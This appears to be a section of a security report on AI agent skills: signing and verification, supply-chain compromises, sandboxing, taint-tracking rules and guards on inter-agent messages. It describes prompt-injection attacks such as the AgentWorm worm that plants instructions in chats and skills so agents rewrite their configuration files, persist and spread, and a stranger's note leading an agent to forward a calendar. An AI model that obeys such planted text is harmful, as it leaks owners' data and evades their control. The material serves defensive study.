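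A hash does not identify who made the file. If Ana downloads trip-costs and its hash from the same website, an attacker who controls the website can replace both. A signature solves this with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The publisher uses a private key, which they keep secret, to compute a signature from the file, and gives out the public key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid one.

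Ana still needs to know whose public key she has. A certificate links a key to a name, and another party vouches for that link by signing the certificate. Someone else may vouch for that party in turn, and so on, until the chain reaches a root certificate that Ana has decided to trust.

### How NVIDIA signs a skill

A signature on SKILL.md alone would not protect a skill's scripts. Separate signatures on each file would reveal an altered script, but not a missing file or an old version of one file mixed with new versions of the others. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format avoids these problems by listing the hash of every file and signing the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). It stores the list and signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the original files.

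The Open Source Security Foundation released the signing format for AI models, which, like skills, consist of several files that belong together. NVIDIA has used it to sign the models in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In 2026, NVIDIA extended the method to skills, work it describes as "publicly experimenting".

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* sets out six steps:

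1. Scan the complete folder with SkillSpector.
2. Review the findings, and fix or accept each one.
3. Complete the skill card, which describes the skill for people deciding whether to use it.
4. Sign the exact folder that will go out.
5. Publish the signature with the skill, as a file called skill.oms.sig in the same folder.
6. Verify the signature on installation.

Signing comes after the review because any later correction would break the signature.

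A skill card lists the skill's owner, licence, dependencies, limitations and known risks. In NVIDIA's example of a skill for cuOpt, its route-planning software, a developer can look up who wrote the skill, what it connects to besides cuOpt, and whether anyone has tested the software on real routes. If the card is in the signed folder, the signature covers it and nobody can alter it unnoticed, but the card is still the publisher's own description. NVIDIA also offers a tool that fills in the required fields for a person to check.

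A newer version of the procedure, NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, adds a test of usefulness. Agents attempt the same tasks with and without the skill, and NVIDIA does not consider the skill ready unless it improves their results. In this version, SkillSpector skips some files in the folder, including the evaluation files. The signature covers everything, so a valid signature does not mean that the scanner examined every file.

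### Three changes to a signed skill

Suppose the publisher of trip-costs signs it in this format, and that currencies.md tells the agent to fetch the day's exchange rates from a web page. The signed list would look roughly like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
SKILL.md         7c1e...
currencies.md    b52a...
split.py         e09f...
```

Ana's verification program first uses the publisher's public key to check the signature on the list. It then computes the hash of each file in her folder and compares it with the list. Finally, it looks for files that are not on the list.

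If an attacker changes one line of split.py, its hash might become 31d8, which doesn't match the hash in the list, so verification fails. The attacker could put the new hash in the list, but then the list would no longer match the signature. The attacker could also re-sign the list with their own key, but that signature would pass only if Ana accepted the key.

Suppose the attacker leaves the three files alone and adds a fourth, notes.md. All the listed hashes still match, but strict verification, which NVIDIA recommends for production use, fails because notes.md is not on the list. However, the sample commands in NVIDIA's announcement turn on an option to ignore unsigned files, which lets the altered folder pass. The signed SKILL.md does not mention notes.md, but an agent looking through the folder could still read it and follow any instructions in it.

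| Change | Strict verification | Ignoring unsigned files |
|---|---|---|
| One line of split.py | Fails | Fails |
| An added file, notes.md | Fails | Passes |
| The web page with exchange rates | Passes | Passes |

The change to the web page passes the check, as it would have in AIR's test, because currencies.md contains only the page's address, which stays the same. The publisher could add a hash of the page's text to the skill, but the exchange rates on the page are supposed to change daily, so the check would fail after each update.

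A check on installation also misses later edits to the skill. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes checking while the agent runs. Each agent gets a certificate containing a single hash, computed from the identifier, version, file hash and permissions of every skill it has. The agent keeps its access to other systems only while a fresh calculation gives the same result, so adding or changing a skill cuts off that access. The calculation leaves out the agent's memories because they change all the time, so text planted in a memory file would not affect the hash. For tools whose code is secret, the hash covers only a public description, so the provider could change the code without changing the hash.

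### Sigstore and signed agent cards

Publishers who sign with long-lived private keys have to store them safely and replace them if they leak. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by issuing a new certificate for each signing. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies Sigstore to agent cards, the documents in which agents describe themselves and their abilities to other agents.

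Rossoctl, Red Hat's software for managing agents, already checks an agent's identity while the agent is running. Suppose Ana's agent books mountain huts through a booking agent that Rossoctl manages. The check confirms that the booking agent's card, which includes its address, comes from the real booking agent. But if an attacker has altered the stored card to send customers to a different address, the real agent will present the altered card and the check will still pass. Red Hat therefore wants a second signature from the automated job that produced the card.

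That job runs on GitHub and can prove its identity with a temporary login token. Sigstore's certificate service checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for minutes, that links a new key to the job. The job signs the card, along with a record of the code repository, the exact version of the code and the job that built it. Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public log that allows additions but no changes, and the job discards its private key. The log shows when the job signed the card, so anyone can later confirm that the certificate was valid then. A publisher can also search the log for signatures it did not make.

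Before using a card, Rossoctl checks the signature, the log entry and whether the job and repository are the expected ones. The altered card in the hut example would fail these checks. The signature made when the card was built shows where the card came from, and the identity check at run time shows which agent is presenting it.

In Red Hat's current design, however, Rossoctl accepts cards without a Sigstore signature even when enforcement is on, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. Gradual adoption is sensible, but it leaves a large gap until Rossoctl rejects unsigned cards, because an attacker who can replace a stored card could leave the signature off.

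Neither check establishes that an agent can perform the skills listed on its card, as Red Hat acknowledges. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a separate signed credential for each advertised skill, tied to one agent's identity. This would stop one agent from using another's credential, but a credential proves an ability only if the issuer tested for it, so the paper's conclusion that an agent then cannot advertise abilities it lacks is too strong.

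### Valid signatures on malicious software

NVIDIA's documentation states that signing "does not prove a skill is safe". Careless publishers and criminals can sign harmful skills too. The *Subvert Trust Controls* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists many groups that have signed malware. AppleJeus, for example, had a valid signature based on a certificate from the company Sectigo. Sigstore's public service issues certificates to ordinary accounts, so the 12 publishers behind ClawHavoc could have signed all their skills.

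Signing is more useful when the marketplace knows who the signer is, so Li and colleagues propose requiring signatures from verified publishers. A banned criminal would then need a new verified identity, which is much harder to get than a week-old GitHub account. Li and colleagues also expect the requirement to prevent skills with misleadingly similar names. A verified publisher could still choose such a name, but would be easier to trace.

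Attackers can also steal an honest publisher's keys. In 2022 the LAPSUS$ group leaked two of NVIDIA's signing certificates, and within days criminals were using them to sign malware, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. The certificates had expired, but Windows could still load the malware because it made an exception for older certificates. With Sigstore, attackers would have found no comparable key to steal, because its signing keys are discarded after use.

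But an attacker who controls the signing job doesn't need to steal a key. On 11 May 2026, attackers got code into the automated publishing job of TanStack, a set of popular JavaScript tools. They took the job's login token from memory and published 84 malicious package versions with valid Sigstore signatures. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for software builds, points out that the signed records accurately listed the repository, job and branch, so checking those details would not have revealed the attack.

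SLSA's main remedy is isolation. At its third level, one build cannot plant files that another will use, and code running inside a build cannot reach the signing credentials. The malicious packages came from a system that met only the second level, although several reports said it met the third. SLSA also recommends monitoring. Both jobs that released the packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed jobs could have flagged them within minutes.

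Three weeks later, a similar attack hit Red Hat. A malicious extension for a code editor had given the attacker control of a GitHub account, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026). The attacker used the account to tamper with 32 packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026) counts 96 malicious versions, all with valid records of origin.

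This time the record listed the usual repository and job file, but it also showed that the malicious version SafeDep examined came from a temporary branch. The clean version before it had come from the main branch. The package registry, npm, never checked the branch. Red Hat's proposal for agent cards, published two months later, describes checking the signer's repository and job. If owners set the check to cover only those two, it would accept a card signed in the same way from an attacker's branch.

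Both attacks involved ordinary software packages. Most skills need no build, because the published files are the ones the author wrote. Controlling who can change the repository would therefore protect them more than a secure build system would. SLSA has separate requirements for this, which call for a record of whether a change was reviewed and who approved it. An agent owner's software could then refuse a skill whose latest change nobody had reviewed, though this helps little if the attacker owns the repository and appoints the reviewers.

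### Deciding whose signatures to accept

A verification program needs a list of acceptable signers. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a fixed list that gives each signer a maximum clearance. A signer trusted with low-risk skills cannot approve one that handles sensitive data, and the person running the agent must also have sufficient clearance. If any check fails, the agent does not load the skill. The program locks the list before the agent reads anything from outside, so a message in Ana's hiking chat could not cause the agent to add Cole as a trusted signer.

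A company can employ someone to maintain such a list. Ana would probably use whatever list came with her agent, which would give the agent's developer considerable power over which publishers reach her.

Anyone verifying a skill's signature also needs a genuine copy of the signer's certificate. NVIDIA tells users to download its root certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds its skills. An attacker who took over that repository could replace the skills, their signatures and the certificate together. Verification would then succeed for a new user but fail for someone who had saved the original certificate. Distributing the certificate through a separate channel, or including it in the agent's software, would fix this.

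Small publishers might be at a disadvantage if owners began to reject unsigned skills. Signing itself takes little work. Red Hat describes it as one extra step in an existing automated process, and Sigstore removes the need to manage keys. NVIDIA's other steps, such as writing test tasks, running agents on them and accounting for each finding, are much more demanding for someone who wrote a three-file skill in an afternoon. Having to prove an identity may also deter honest people who prefer to publish under a pseudonym.

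A marketplace could take on part of this work by signing the skills it has scanned. To show that this is practical, Li and colleagues cite an existing catalogue that scans and signs skills. Ana would then know that she had the version the marketplace checked, even if the author had never signed anything, but she would not know who the author was.

### Fixing a version and withdrawing a bad one

An owner can get some of the benefit of signing by pinning a skill to one version. In April 2026, GitHub released gh skill, a command-line tool that installs skills from GitHub repositories and can pin each one to a named release or an exact commit, which is a saved state of the repository identified by a hash (GitHub, 2026). The tool skips pinned skills when it updates the others. Publishers can also make releases immutable, so that even someone who takes over the repository cannot alter them. Without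 that setting, pinning to a commit is safer, because someone can move a release name to different files.

Locking a skill to one version helps only if that version is clean. Anyone who first installed the copied Paperclip skills after 11 July would have locked in the malicious version. Locking also delays fixes to legitimate skills, so the owner has to decide when to update, preferably after someone has reviewed the changes.

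The gh skill tool records where a skill came from by writing the repository, version and hash into the top of SKILL.md. The record stays with the skill when someone copies it, but it is unsigned, so anyone who can edit the skill can also change the record. Writing to SKILL.md also conflicts with NVIDIA's method because it changes the file's hash. A signed NVIDIA skill installed with gh skill should therefore fail verification even when nothing is wrong with it, and the owner would have to verify a clean copy first.

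Withdrawing a skill is harder than fixing it. A signature stays valid after researchers discover that the skill steals passwords, because the files haven't changed since the publisher signed them. The expiry of a Sigstore certificate doesn't invalidate the signature either, because the log keeps old signatures checkable. Li and colleagues call for a revocation channel that would reach installed copies. In the simplest version, agents would regularly download a list of hashes of withdrawn skills and refuse to load any skill that matched.

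Such a list would catch exact copies on any marketplace or laptop, including those that remained after the takedown of the Paperclip campaign, but it would miss a copy with even one character changed. Blocking a signer would cover everything that signer had released, but if the key was stolen, it would also disable the victim's legitimate skills. Whoever ran the list could also block legitimate skills by mistake, so publishers would need a quick way to appeal.

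### Few agents check by default

In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* still listed a Sigstore-like system for skill marketplaces as future work. NVIDIA has since made signed skills available, and its *What Are Agent Skills?* lists GitHub, skills.sh, ClawHub and Hugging Face as places that distribute skills. The signature is stored in the skill's folder, so it can be copied with the skill to any of them. But NVIDIA leaves verification to the owner, who must install and run a separate program, or to a company's automated checks.

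The installation procedures that GitHub and Anthropic document don't include a signature check. GitHub warns that it has not verified the skills its tool installs and that they may contain malicious scripts. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code plug-ins, which can contain skills, are updated without fixed versions or a hash check, so reinstalling one fetches whatever is in the repository at that moment. This warning applies when the operator of a plug-in marketplace has not tied the plug-in's entry to an exact commit, an option Anthropic documents.

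Publishing a hash is not enough either if the installer doesn't enforce it. Until a flaw came to light in April, OpenClaw could install plug-in archives from ClawHub without enforcing the hashes meant to protect them, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42428* (2026). An attacker who altered an archive on its way to the owner would have gone unnoticed, even if the hash needed to detect the change was available.

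## Sandboxing agents and protecting their configuration files

A sandbox works outside the model, so it can still protect an owner whose agent has accepted a malicious skill or message. The AgentWorm paper tested a sandbox alongside two other defences.

### Warnings, blocked commands and a container

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on four of its five models, all except Nemotron-3-Super. With no defence, 65% of attacks on those four models succeeded in all three phases: persistence, execution and propagation.

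The researchers first tried written warnings, based on templates and guides that OpenClaw users share. The mildest told the agent to be careful with external actions and to ask when in doubt. The second added that text from web pages, emails and other users should be treated as data, never as instructions. The strictest also forbade the agent to change its own configuration files because of a chat message, a web page or a skill's setup notes.

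| Warning | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Outside text is data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| No changes to configuration files | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

Half of the attacks through a skill still worked under the strictest warning, even though the warning described them almost exactly. The success rate of these attacks rose from 65% to 75% when the researchers added the second warning, but each figure comes from 60 trials, so the six-trial difference could easily be chance.

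When the strictest warning failed, the agent had usually read the ban and the worm's steps in the same file, given them equal weight and followed the steps, which were more concrete. This explains why an infected agent keeps following the steps, but not why it first saved them, which the ban also prohibited. In *Mind Viruses*, a short warning stopped nearly all infections, but that study used newer models and different attacks.

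Next, the researchers either switched off OpenClaw's command tool or limited it to six commands that only read or display information. The payload never ran, but the agent still saved the worm's instructions in 75% of trials (79% without the restriction) and passed the worm on in 70% (76% without). Limits on commands do not affect OpenClaw's separate tool for writing files. The official success rate fell to zero only because an attack had to complete all three phases to count as a success.

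Even against the payload, the restriction may be less effective than this result suggests. Zhang and colleagues say their third payload, which fetches instructions from the attacker's server, was designed to work without the command tool, but in this test it used a download command, which the restriction blocked. A version that used the agent's web tool would probably have run.

Finally, they ran all of the agent's tools in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. None of the three phases succeeded with any model, route or payload.

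### Why the container worked

OpenClaw's main program, which assembles the context window and calls the model, ran on the host computer, and only the tools ran in a container. If an attacked agent agreed to edit AGENTS.md, its file tool changed a copy in the container, and that copy disappeared when the session ended. The next session started from the original on the host, so the attack failed even if the model had complied.

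This protection depends on how much of the agent's workspace the owner shares with the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes three settings:

| Access to the workspace | What the agent's tools see | Effect of an edit to AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| None (default) | A separate workspace | Changes only the sandbox's copy |
| Read-only | The real workspace, with file editing switched off | Fails |
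| Read-write | The real workspace | Changes the file on the host |

An owner who chooses read-write access so that the agent can keep its notes gives up the protection that stopped AgentWorm.

The container's lifetime also matters. Zhang and colleagues describe a container that lasts for only one session, but OpenClaw now gives each agent a single container and workspace by default and keeps them between sessions, according to its *Configuration*. If a stranger plants an edited copy during one conversation, a later session in the same sandbox could therefore read it. Choosing one container per session gives owners the protection that the experiment tested.

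### What each restriction costs

Suppose Ana turns on OpenClaw's sandbox with its default settings and asks her agent to split the costs of a hiking trip. OpenClaw copies her installed skills into the sandbox, so the agent can read her trip-costs skill. It can't open the folder where she keeps her receipts, so she has to send them as attachments. The container has no network connection, so the agent's commands can't download the day's exchange rate for a receipt in euros or install a missing program.

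A skill that uses a paid service would also lack its access key, because the sandbox does not inherit the host settings where programs store such keys. Ana can share her receipts folder, turn on the network or supply the key, but each change also gives a malicious skill more access.

By default, commands run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can change files only in the project folder but can read most of the computer, because programming tools depend on files stored elsewhere. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that this may leave sensitive files readable, such as those containing access keys. Codex also blocks network access by default, which stops commands from uploading what they read but also from downloading software the project needs.

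Broad read access is much less dangerous without a way to send data out. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* applies what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, sensitive data and outside communication. An agent that has all three is likely to leak data eventually, and a sandbox can remove one of them. But an agent that reads and answers Ana's email needs all three, so a sandbox cannot completely remove any of them without stopping the agent from doing its job.

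Limiting an agent to a list of permitted websites is less disruptive than cutting off its network access, but attackers can also use the permitted sites. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw in a sandbox, blocks every destination that isn't on its list. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* shows that the list included ClawHub, GitHub and Telegram in April. An agent could still download a malicious skill from ClawHub, and an attacker could receive stolen files through an ordinary GitHub or Telegram account. Narrower rules help. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound* explains that NemoClaw can also restrict requests by program, type and the part of a site they reach.

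Access keys can stay outside the sandbox. Strands Box, a sandbox that Amazon's cloud division AWS released in October 2026, gives the agent a placeholder instead of a real key. A gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request leaves the sandbox (Help Net Security, *Strands Box*, 2026). Malware searching the agent's environment for keys would find only placeholders. A hijacked agent could still use the keys through the gateway, so AWS also lets owners set limits, such as $100 a day on payments.

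### What can still go wrong inside a sandbox

A sandboxed agent can still send messages. OpenClaw's main program runs outside the sandbox and continues to deliver replies, and the tools allowed inside by default include one for sending messages to other sessions. Ana's agent could therefore recommend Cole's malicious skill to everyone in the hiking chat while his message is in its context window.

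Zhang and colleagues tested for propagation in a new channel, so they would not have counted this. Their result shows that the worm could not outlast the conversation, but it does not rule out that the worm could spread.

OpenClaw's developers say their sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", and some attacks succeed without breaking a sandbox. In OpenAI's example, an agent adds malicious code to a formatting tool in the project folder, and the editor runs that tool outside the sandbox when the user next saves a file. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* mentions seven case studies of similar failures caused by interactions between coding agents and trusted software outside their sandboxes.

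Making only the configuration files read-only takes less work than putting everything in a disposable container. Codex does this with folders that hold its own settings and those of the version-control program Git, while the rest of the project stays editable. In OpenClaw, if only Ana had been able to change AGENTS.md, AgentWorm could not have made the edit it needed to survive a restart. Ana would have to make any legitimate changes herself, which is a small burden if they are rare. An attacker could still target MEMORY.md, because an agent with lasting memory must be able to write to it.

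### How many owners use these controls

Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub on 27 April 2026 for openclaw.json, the file that stores OpenClaw's settings. They found 104 files in 88 repositories and could analyse 82 after removing duplicates and unreadable files. None of the 82 had the sandbox turned on, and only three restricted commands, but 51 (62%) had login protection, which controls who can connect to the agent.

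Login protection helps against strangers who try to connect directly, but AgentWorm arrives through a chat the owner has already connected. Among 36 files that users published as backups, 29 had login protection and none had the sandbox or command limits. Zhang and colleagues infer that these owners had thought about security but protected the wrong boundary. Some may instead have kept a setting from an installer or template.

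The search may also have missed some sandboxes. Zhang and colleagues say they checked the setting `tools.sandbox`. In OpenClaw's current documentation, that setting only determines which tools the agent may use inside a sandbox, and `agents.defaults.sandbox.mode` turns the sandbox on. If this was already true in April, the count may have been zero partly because they checked the wrong setting.

The files are also a poor sample of OpenClaw's users. Many were templates, and Zhang and colleagues classed only 14 as active deployments. Those 14 were not a random sample, since careful owners are probably less likely to publish their settings. None of them had a sandbox, but even in a random sample of 14, that result would be compatible with up to 23% of all deployments having one, at the 95% confidence level.

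Some owners instead isolate the whole program on a separate computer or virtual machine, as Thoughtworks recommends. The Bau Lab ran its agents on virtual machines. This kind of isolation might not show up in openclaw.json. Few people probably turn on a protection that is off by default, and the survey is consistent with that, but it can't establish how few do.

Zhang and colleagues also scanned 393 shared templates for SOUL.md. They found security rules in 45% of them, mostly about privacy, such as a ban on recording access keys. They say in one passage that fewer than five templates protected configuration files, and in another that none did. Very few, if any, of the owners who copied these templates would have had the strictest warning from the experiment.

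### When approval prompts become a burden

An owner can also have the agent ask before it runs a command. This leaves the agent with more abilities than a sandbox does, but it takes the owner's time and attention. Zhang and colleagues cite 14 GitHub complaints about OpenClaw's approval system from February to April 2026. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals, which would be 120 to 180 requests at ten seconds each, and then switched to a weaker setting.

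Zhang and colleagues conclude that this burden drives people to abandon protection. The operator's story supports that, but it is one person's account, and the other complaints are about software faults. In one, choosing "Always Allow" for a harmless command permanently approved the program that runs all commands, so the agent could then run anything without asking. In another, a security setting had no effect. Either fault could remove an owner's protection without the owner deciding to give it up.

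Help Net Security reports that many agents now run in what AWS calls "YOLO mode", with no human review of each action. This may be another sign that people dislike frequent prompts, but owners may also choose the mode for speed or because they trust the agent.

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts by making routine actions safer. Codex can edit files in the project folder without asking, but needs approval for actions outside its limits. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes an optional mode that lets Claude Code run sandboxed commands without asking. OpenAI combines sandboxing with automatic review for persistent agents that it runs itself. Automatic review avoids human fatigue, but if the reviewer relies on a language model, an attacker may be able to mislead it too.

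OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, added one-time approvals that expire if an automated task changes its behaviour, according to TechSpot. This should spare owners from approving the same task repeatedly while still alerting them when it does something new.

### RTW-A, a rule about the order of actions

Suppose Cole's message in the hiking chat asks agents to remember that he should get a copy of every new calendar entry. Ana's agent saves the request in its notes. The next day it reads the notes, treats the request as guidance and sends Cole her calendar. Agents need to save notes, read them and send messages, but together these steps let a stranger instruct Ana's agent through her own files.

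Ordinary permissions are too blunt to prevent this. Blocking file writes had left Zha and Wang's worm able to spread, and turning off messaging instead left it able to persist. Only removing both permissions stopped both, and the agent could then do very little. They therefore designed RTW-A, a defence that blocks the dangerous sequence:

outside text written to file *f* → *f* read as guidance → high-risk action

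RTW-A distinguishes exposed reads from opaque reads. In an exposed read, the file's text enters the model's context window or another component that can act on it. In an opaque read, an ordinary program examines the file and returns only a limited result, such as "valid" or an error code. Opaque reads remain available because they cannot carry instructions to the model.

The defence marks a file as tainted if it came from outside or if the agent wrote it after reading untrusted text. For each ordinary file, the basic rule allows any number of exposed reads followed by any number of writes that might contain outside text. After such a write, the agent may not read the file back into its context window. Zha and Wang then give a looser version for use while the agent is running:

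tainted file + exposed read + high-risk abilities = deny

The agent can therefore read a tainted file if it first gives up its high-risk abilities. These include running commands, using the network, changing configuration files and sending messages to other agents or outside systems.

Chat messages need separate treatment because the agent reads them before writing anything to a file. After the agent reads a stranger's message, the software treats the agent as contaminated. The agent can still summarise or classify text, but the software blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval. The restriction ends when the software clears the context window or a check outside the model approves the content.

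Configuration files such as AGENTS.md are sealed while the agent runs, and only a trusted update from outside can change them. The agent can propose memory entries, but software checks each entry's format, source, scope, authority and lifetime before deciding whether to load it in later sessions. A structured entry recording that Ana prefers morning trains could pass, while an instruction to forward her calendar would fail. Zha and Wang accept that this restricts free-form memory. A false fact in the right format, such as a new bank account number for the hiking club, might also pass unless the source check caught it.

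Their theorem states that attacker-controlled text cannot complete the sequence across any number of agents or files. The proof has two cases. If the text comes back through a file, the software blocks the exposed read. If it arrives from outside for the first time, the software allows the read but blocks the high-risk action. The argument works if four assumptions hold:

- The software checks every exposed read and every high-risk action.
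- Labels survive restarts and stay with a file when someone renames it.
- The system starts with files whose trusted or untrusted status is correct.
- Only a mechanism outside the model can remove a label.

The first assumption is hard to meet when an agent can run any command. The agent could use a script to copy a tainted file, and the copy would look clean unless the software also tracked what scripts do. Zha and Wang say systems with such direct file access would need extra enforcement by the operating system or a container.

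The third assumption causes problems for skills. A skill downloaded from ClawHub starts as untrusted, so an agent that reads its instructions would lose abilities that many skills need. If a valid signature is enough to make a skill trusted, a malicious skill that has one will be trusted too.

The proof assumes that the software always denies a high-risk action by a contaminated agent, but the design also lets an owner approve it. An owner who is used to clicking "yes" could complete the attack. But denying every such action would seriously restrict agents in group chats. For example, Ana's agent could read Cole's question about the next trip but might not be able to post an answer.

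Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on one of their three agent programs and report that it blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work. But they don't say how many trials they ran, how many legitimate actions RTW-A blocked by mistake or how much it slowed the agent. The security argument is clear, but the claim that agents remain useful needs much better evidence.

Strands Box, a working product in preview for Macs with Apple's own chips, already applies rules about the order of actions. Its checkpoints for commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic share one history, so an owner can, for example, block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a customer file, whichever tool it used. But if the owner grants the agent direct access to a file, reads and writes to it don't appear in the history, so the first assumption behind RTW-A would fail for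 that file.

Its designer, Marc Brooker, acknowledges that the rules can be hard to read and write, and that faults in the added software could let an agent bypass them. AWS offers a skill that helps coding agents write the rules. An owner who uses it should check that the agent has not given itself more access than it needs.

### What agents isolate by default

Five current products make different choices about isolation:

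| Product | Sandbox by default | Access to files | Access to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Off | When on, a separate workspace | When on, none |
| NemoClaw | On | Can write to a few folders; system folders are read-only | Listed destinations; others need approval |
| Codex | On | Can write in the project folder, except protected parts; can read most files | None |
| Claude Code | Off | When on, commands can write in the working folder and a temporary one; they can read most files | When on, through a filter whose list of allowed sites starts empty |
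| GitLab Duo | On if the machine supports it | Can write in the working folder and a temporary one; can't read the keys used to log in to servers | A few fixed destinations and approved sites |

OpenClaw 2.0 still leaves its sandbox off by default, although its installer now stops network installations that have no login protection, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. The installer check makes it harder to omit login protection, the most common protection in the GitHub survey, but does not help against instructions that arrive through an approved chat. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the sandbox on unless the owner opts out.

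OpenClaw's current sandbox would frustrate many new owners. With the usual Docker set-up, they have to build a container image before the agent can use the sandbox, and some skills will then lack a program or network connection they need. Codex avoids some of these problems by using restrictions built into the operating system, so commands can use the programs already on the computer. Codex is also easier to confine because most programming happens in one folder, while Ana wants her agent to handle her calendar, receipts and messages.

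The sandbox in Claude Code applies only to commands and the programs they start. The agent's web tools and its tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. Local MCP servers run with the owner's full access. AgentWorm exploited a similar division in OpenClaw, where the file tool could still edit AGENTS.md after the researchers had blocked commands. Claude Code owners therefore need suitable permission rules as well as the sandbox. Sandboxed commands can also read stored passwords and keys unless the owner blocks access.

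NVIDIA's *Network Policies* lists a main folder that an agent in NemoClaw can write to. If AGENTS.md is in that folder and no other rule protects it, a worm could change it and remain in the sandbox. Ana's other files would be safer, but her agent would still be infected. In May, NVIDIA described enforcement of file limits as "best-effort", so operators should test that the limits work on their own machines.

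The same advice applies to GitLab Duo, which runs coding agents as automated jobs. According to GitLab, if the machine cannot create the sandbox, the job runs without one and logs a warning. Administrators can now make such jobs fail instead. Even then, GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects that use their own container images or set-up scripts, because those projects can supply their own version of the sandbox program.

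## Checking the messages that pass between agents

A sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can do to its owner's files, but the agent can usually still write to other agents. Several research groups have therefore tried checking the messages. Most of their experiments use a team of agents under one operator who can read every message, so the results apply only partly to group chats or Moltbook.

### Four agents and their channels

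Researchers treat such a team as a graph, in which each agent is a point and each channel is an arrow from sender to receiver. Suppose Ana's hiking club uses four agents to book mountain huts. The reader agent looks up huts on the web, the treasurer keeps the budget, the planner chooses a hut and the payer can spend the club's money. The three channels are reader → planner, treasurer → planner and planner → payer.

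A false account number on a hut's web page would enter through the reader → planner channel and reach the payer through planner → payer. One way to measure a channel's importance is to count the shortest routes between agents that pass through it. Of the five such routes in this graph, three pass through planner → payer, and each of the other channels carries two.

If the club could run only one guard, the best place for it would be the planner → payer channel, because every payment order passes through it and a short program could check the payee and amount against fixed limits. A guard on the reader → planner channel would check the stranger's text before another model had reworded it, but it would have to interpret prose instead of applying fixed limits.

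If the treasurer also sends the payer a list of approved accounts, the number of routes through planner → payer drops to two, the same as for reader → planner. That channel also becomes less dangerous, because the payer can compare the planner's account number with the list. But the route count would be the same if the treasurer sent the payer only unrelated messages, because the graph shows where messages can go, not whether any agent relies on them.

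### Ranking channels with MESA

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) combines the graph with test runs to estimate how much a false message on each channel would change the final outcome. An operator can then check only the riskiest channels, since checking all of them takes time and blocks some harmless messages.

MESA gives each channel eight scores. Six come from the graph, such as the route count, whether messages can take another route, and how many other channels the sender and receiver have. The other two measure how much accuracy on harmless tasks falls when MESA removes the channel, and when it keeps the channel but replaces its messages with empty filler. MESA converts each score to a rank from 0 to 1, with higher ranks for riskier channels, and averages the eight ranks. It needs no examples of attacks, and weights learned from attack data did no better than the plain average.

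The main test system handled customers' requests for refunds, exchanges and repairs. Its agents filled five roles, including looking up records, applying company policy and supervising, and each of the 20 tasks had a correct decision. The researchers replaced the messages on one channel at a time with plausible falsehoods. An attack succeeded if it caused a task to fail that had previously succeeded. Attacks succeeded about 35% of the time when the agents formed a chain, but only 10% when every agent could write to every other and compare the messages it received.

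The top 10% of channels in MESA's ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for channels chosen at random and 39.6% for the best possible choice. The random figure is probably above 10% because the selection was rounded to whole channels. In the smallest graph, which had four channels, "10%" meant one channel, or 25%. Averaged over the six main layouts, the rounded share is about 15%.

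Li and colleagues then added a detector that checks whether a message agrees with the receiver's other evidence. Guarding the 20% of channels that MESA ranked highest prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for a random 20% and 34.0% for all channels. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 93.3% with MESA's channels guarded, 97.4% with the random ones and 90.9% with all of them. Guarding MESA's channels therefore stopped almost as many attacks as guarding all of them, with higher accuracy on harmless tasks. But the detector missed about two thirds of attacks even when it checked every channel, so a better detector would now help more than better placement.

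Attackers who know which channels have guards can avoid them. In three sparsely connected layouts, they succeeded 58.3% of the time against two fixed guards. Moving the guards at random among the four highest-ranked channels reduced the success rate to 47.8%.

The most damaging channels were internal ones that outsiders would struggle to reach. Attacks on the channels an outsider could more easily influence succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. Reports from the database agent did more harm than messages from the customer-facing agent, because the other agents treated database reports as facts. The hut planner could likewise treat the reader's summary of a web page as fact.

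MESA is least useful when all agents have the same information, as in a group chat. The experiments tested MESA with false facts, so they don't show how well it would place guards against a worm's instructions.

### Finding infected agents with INFA-Guard

Other agents may already have accepted an attacker's false claims by the time a guard finds their source. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attack agents, which the attacker manipulates directly, from infected agents, which answered correctly at first but changed their answers after hearing from other agents. When the researchers dealt only with the attack agents, the infected ones kept spreading the falsehood.

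INFA-Guard converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning. For every agent, a neural network receives the latest message, its difference from the previous one and the average of all messages so far. A sharp change can reveal an infection. The network then estimates the probability that the agent is an attack agent and the probability that it is infected.

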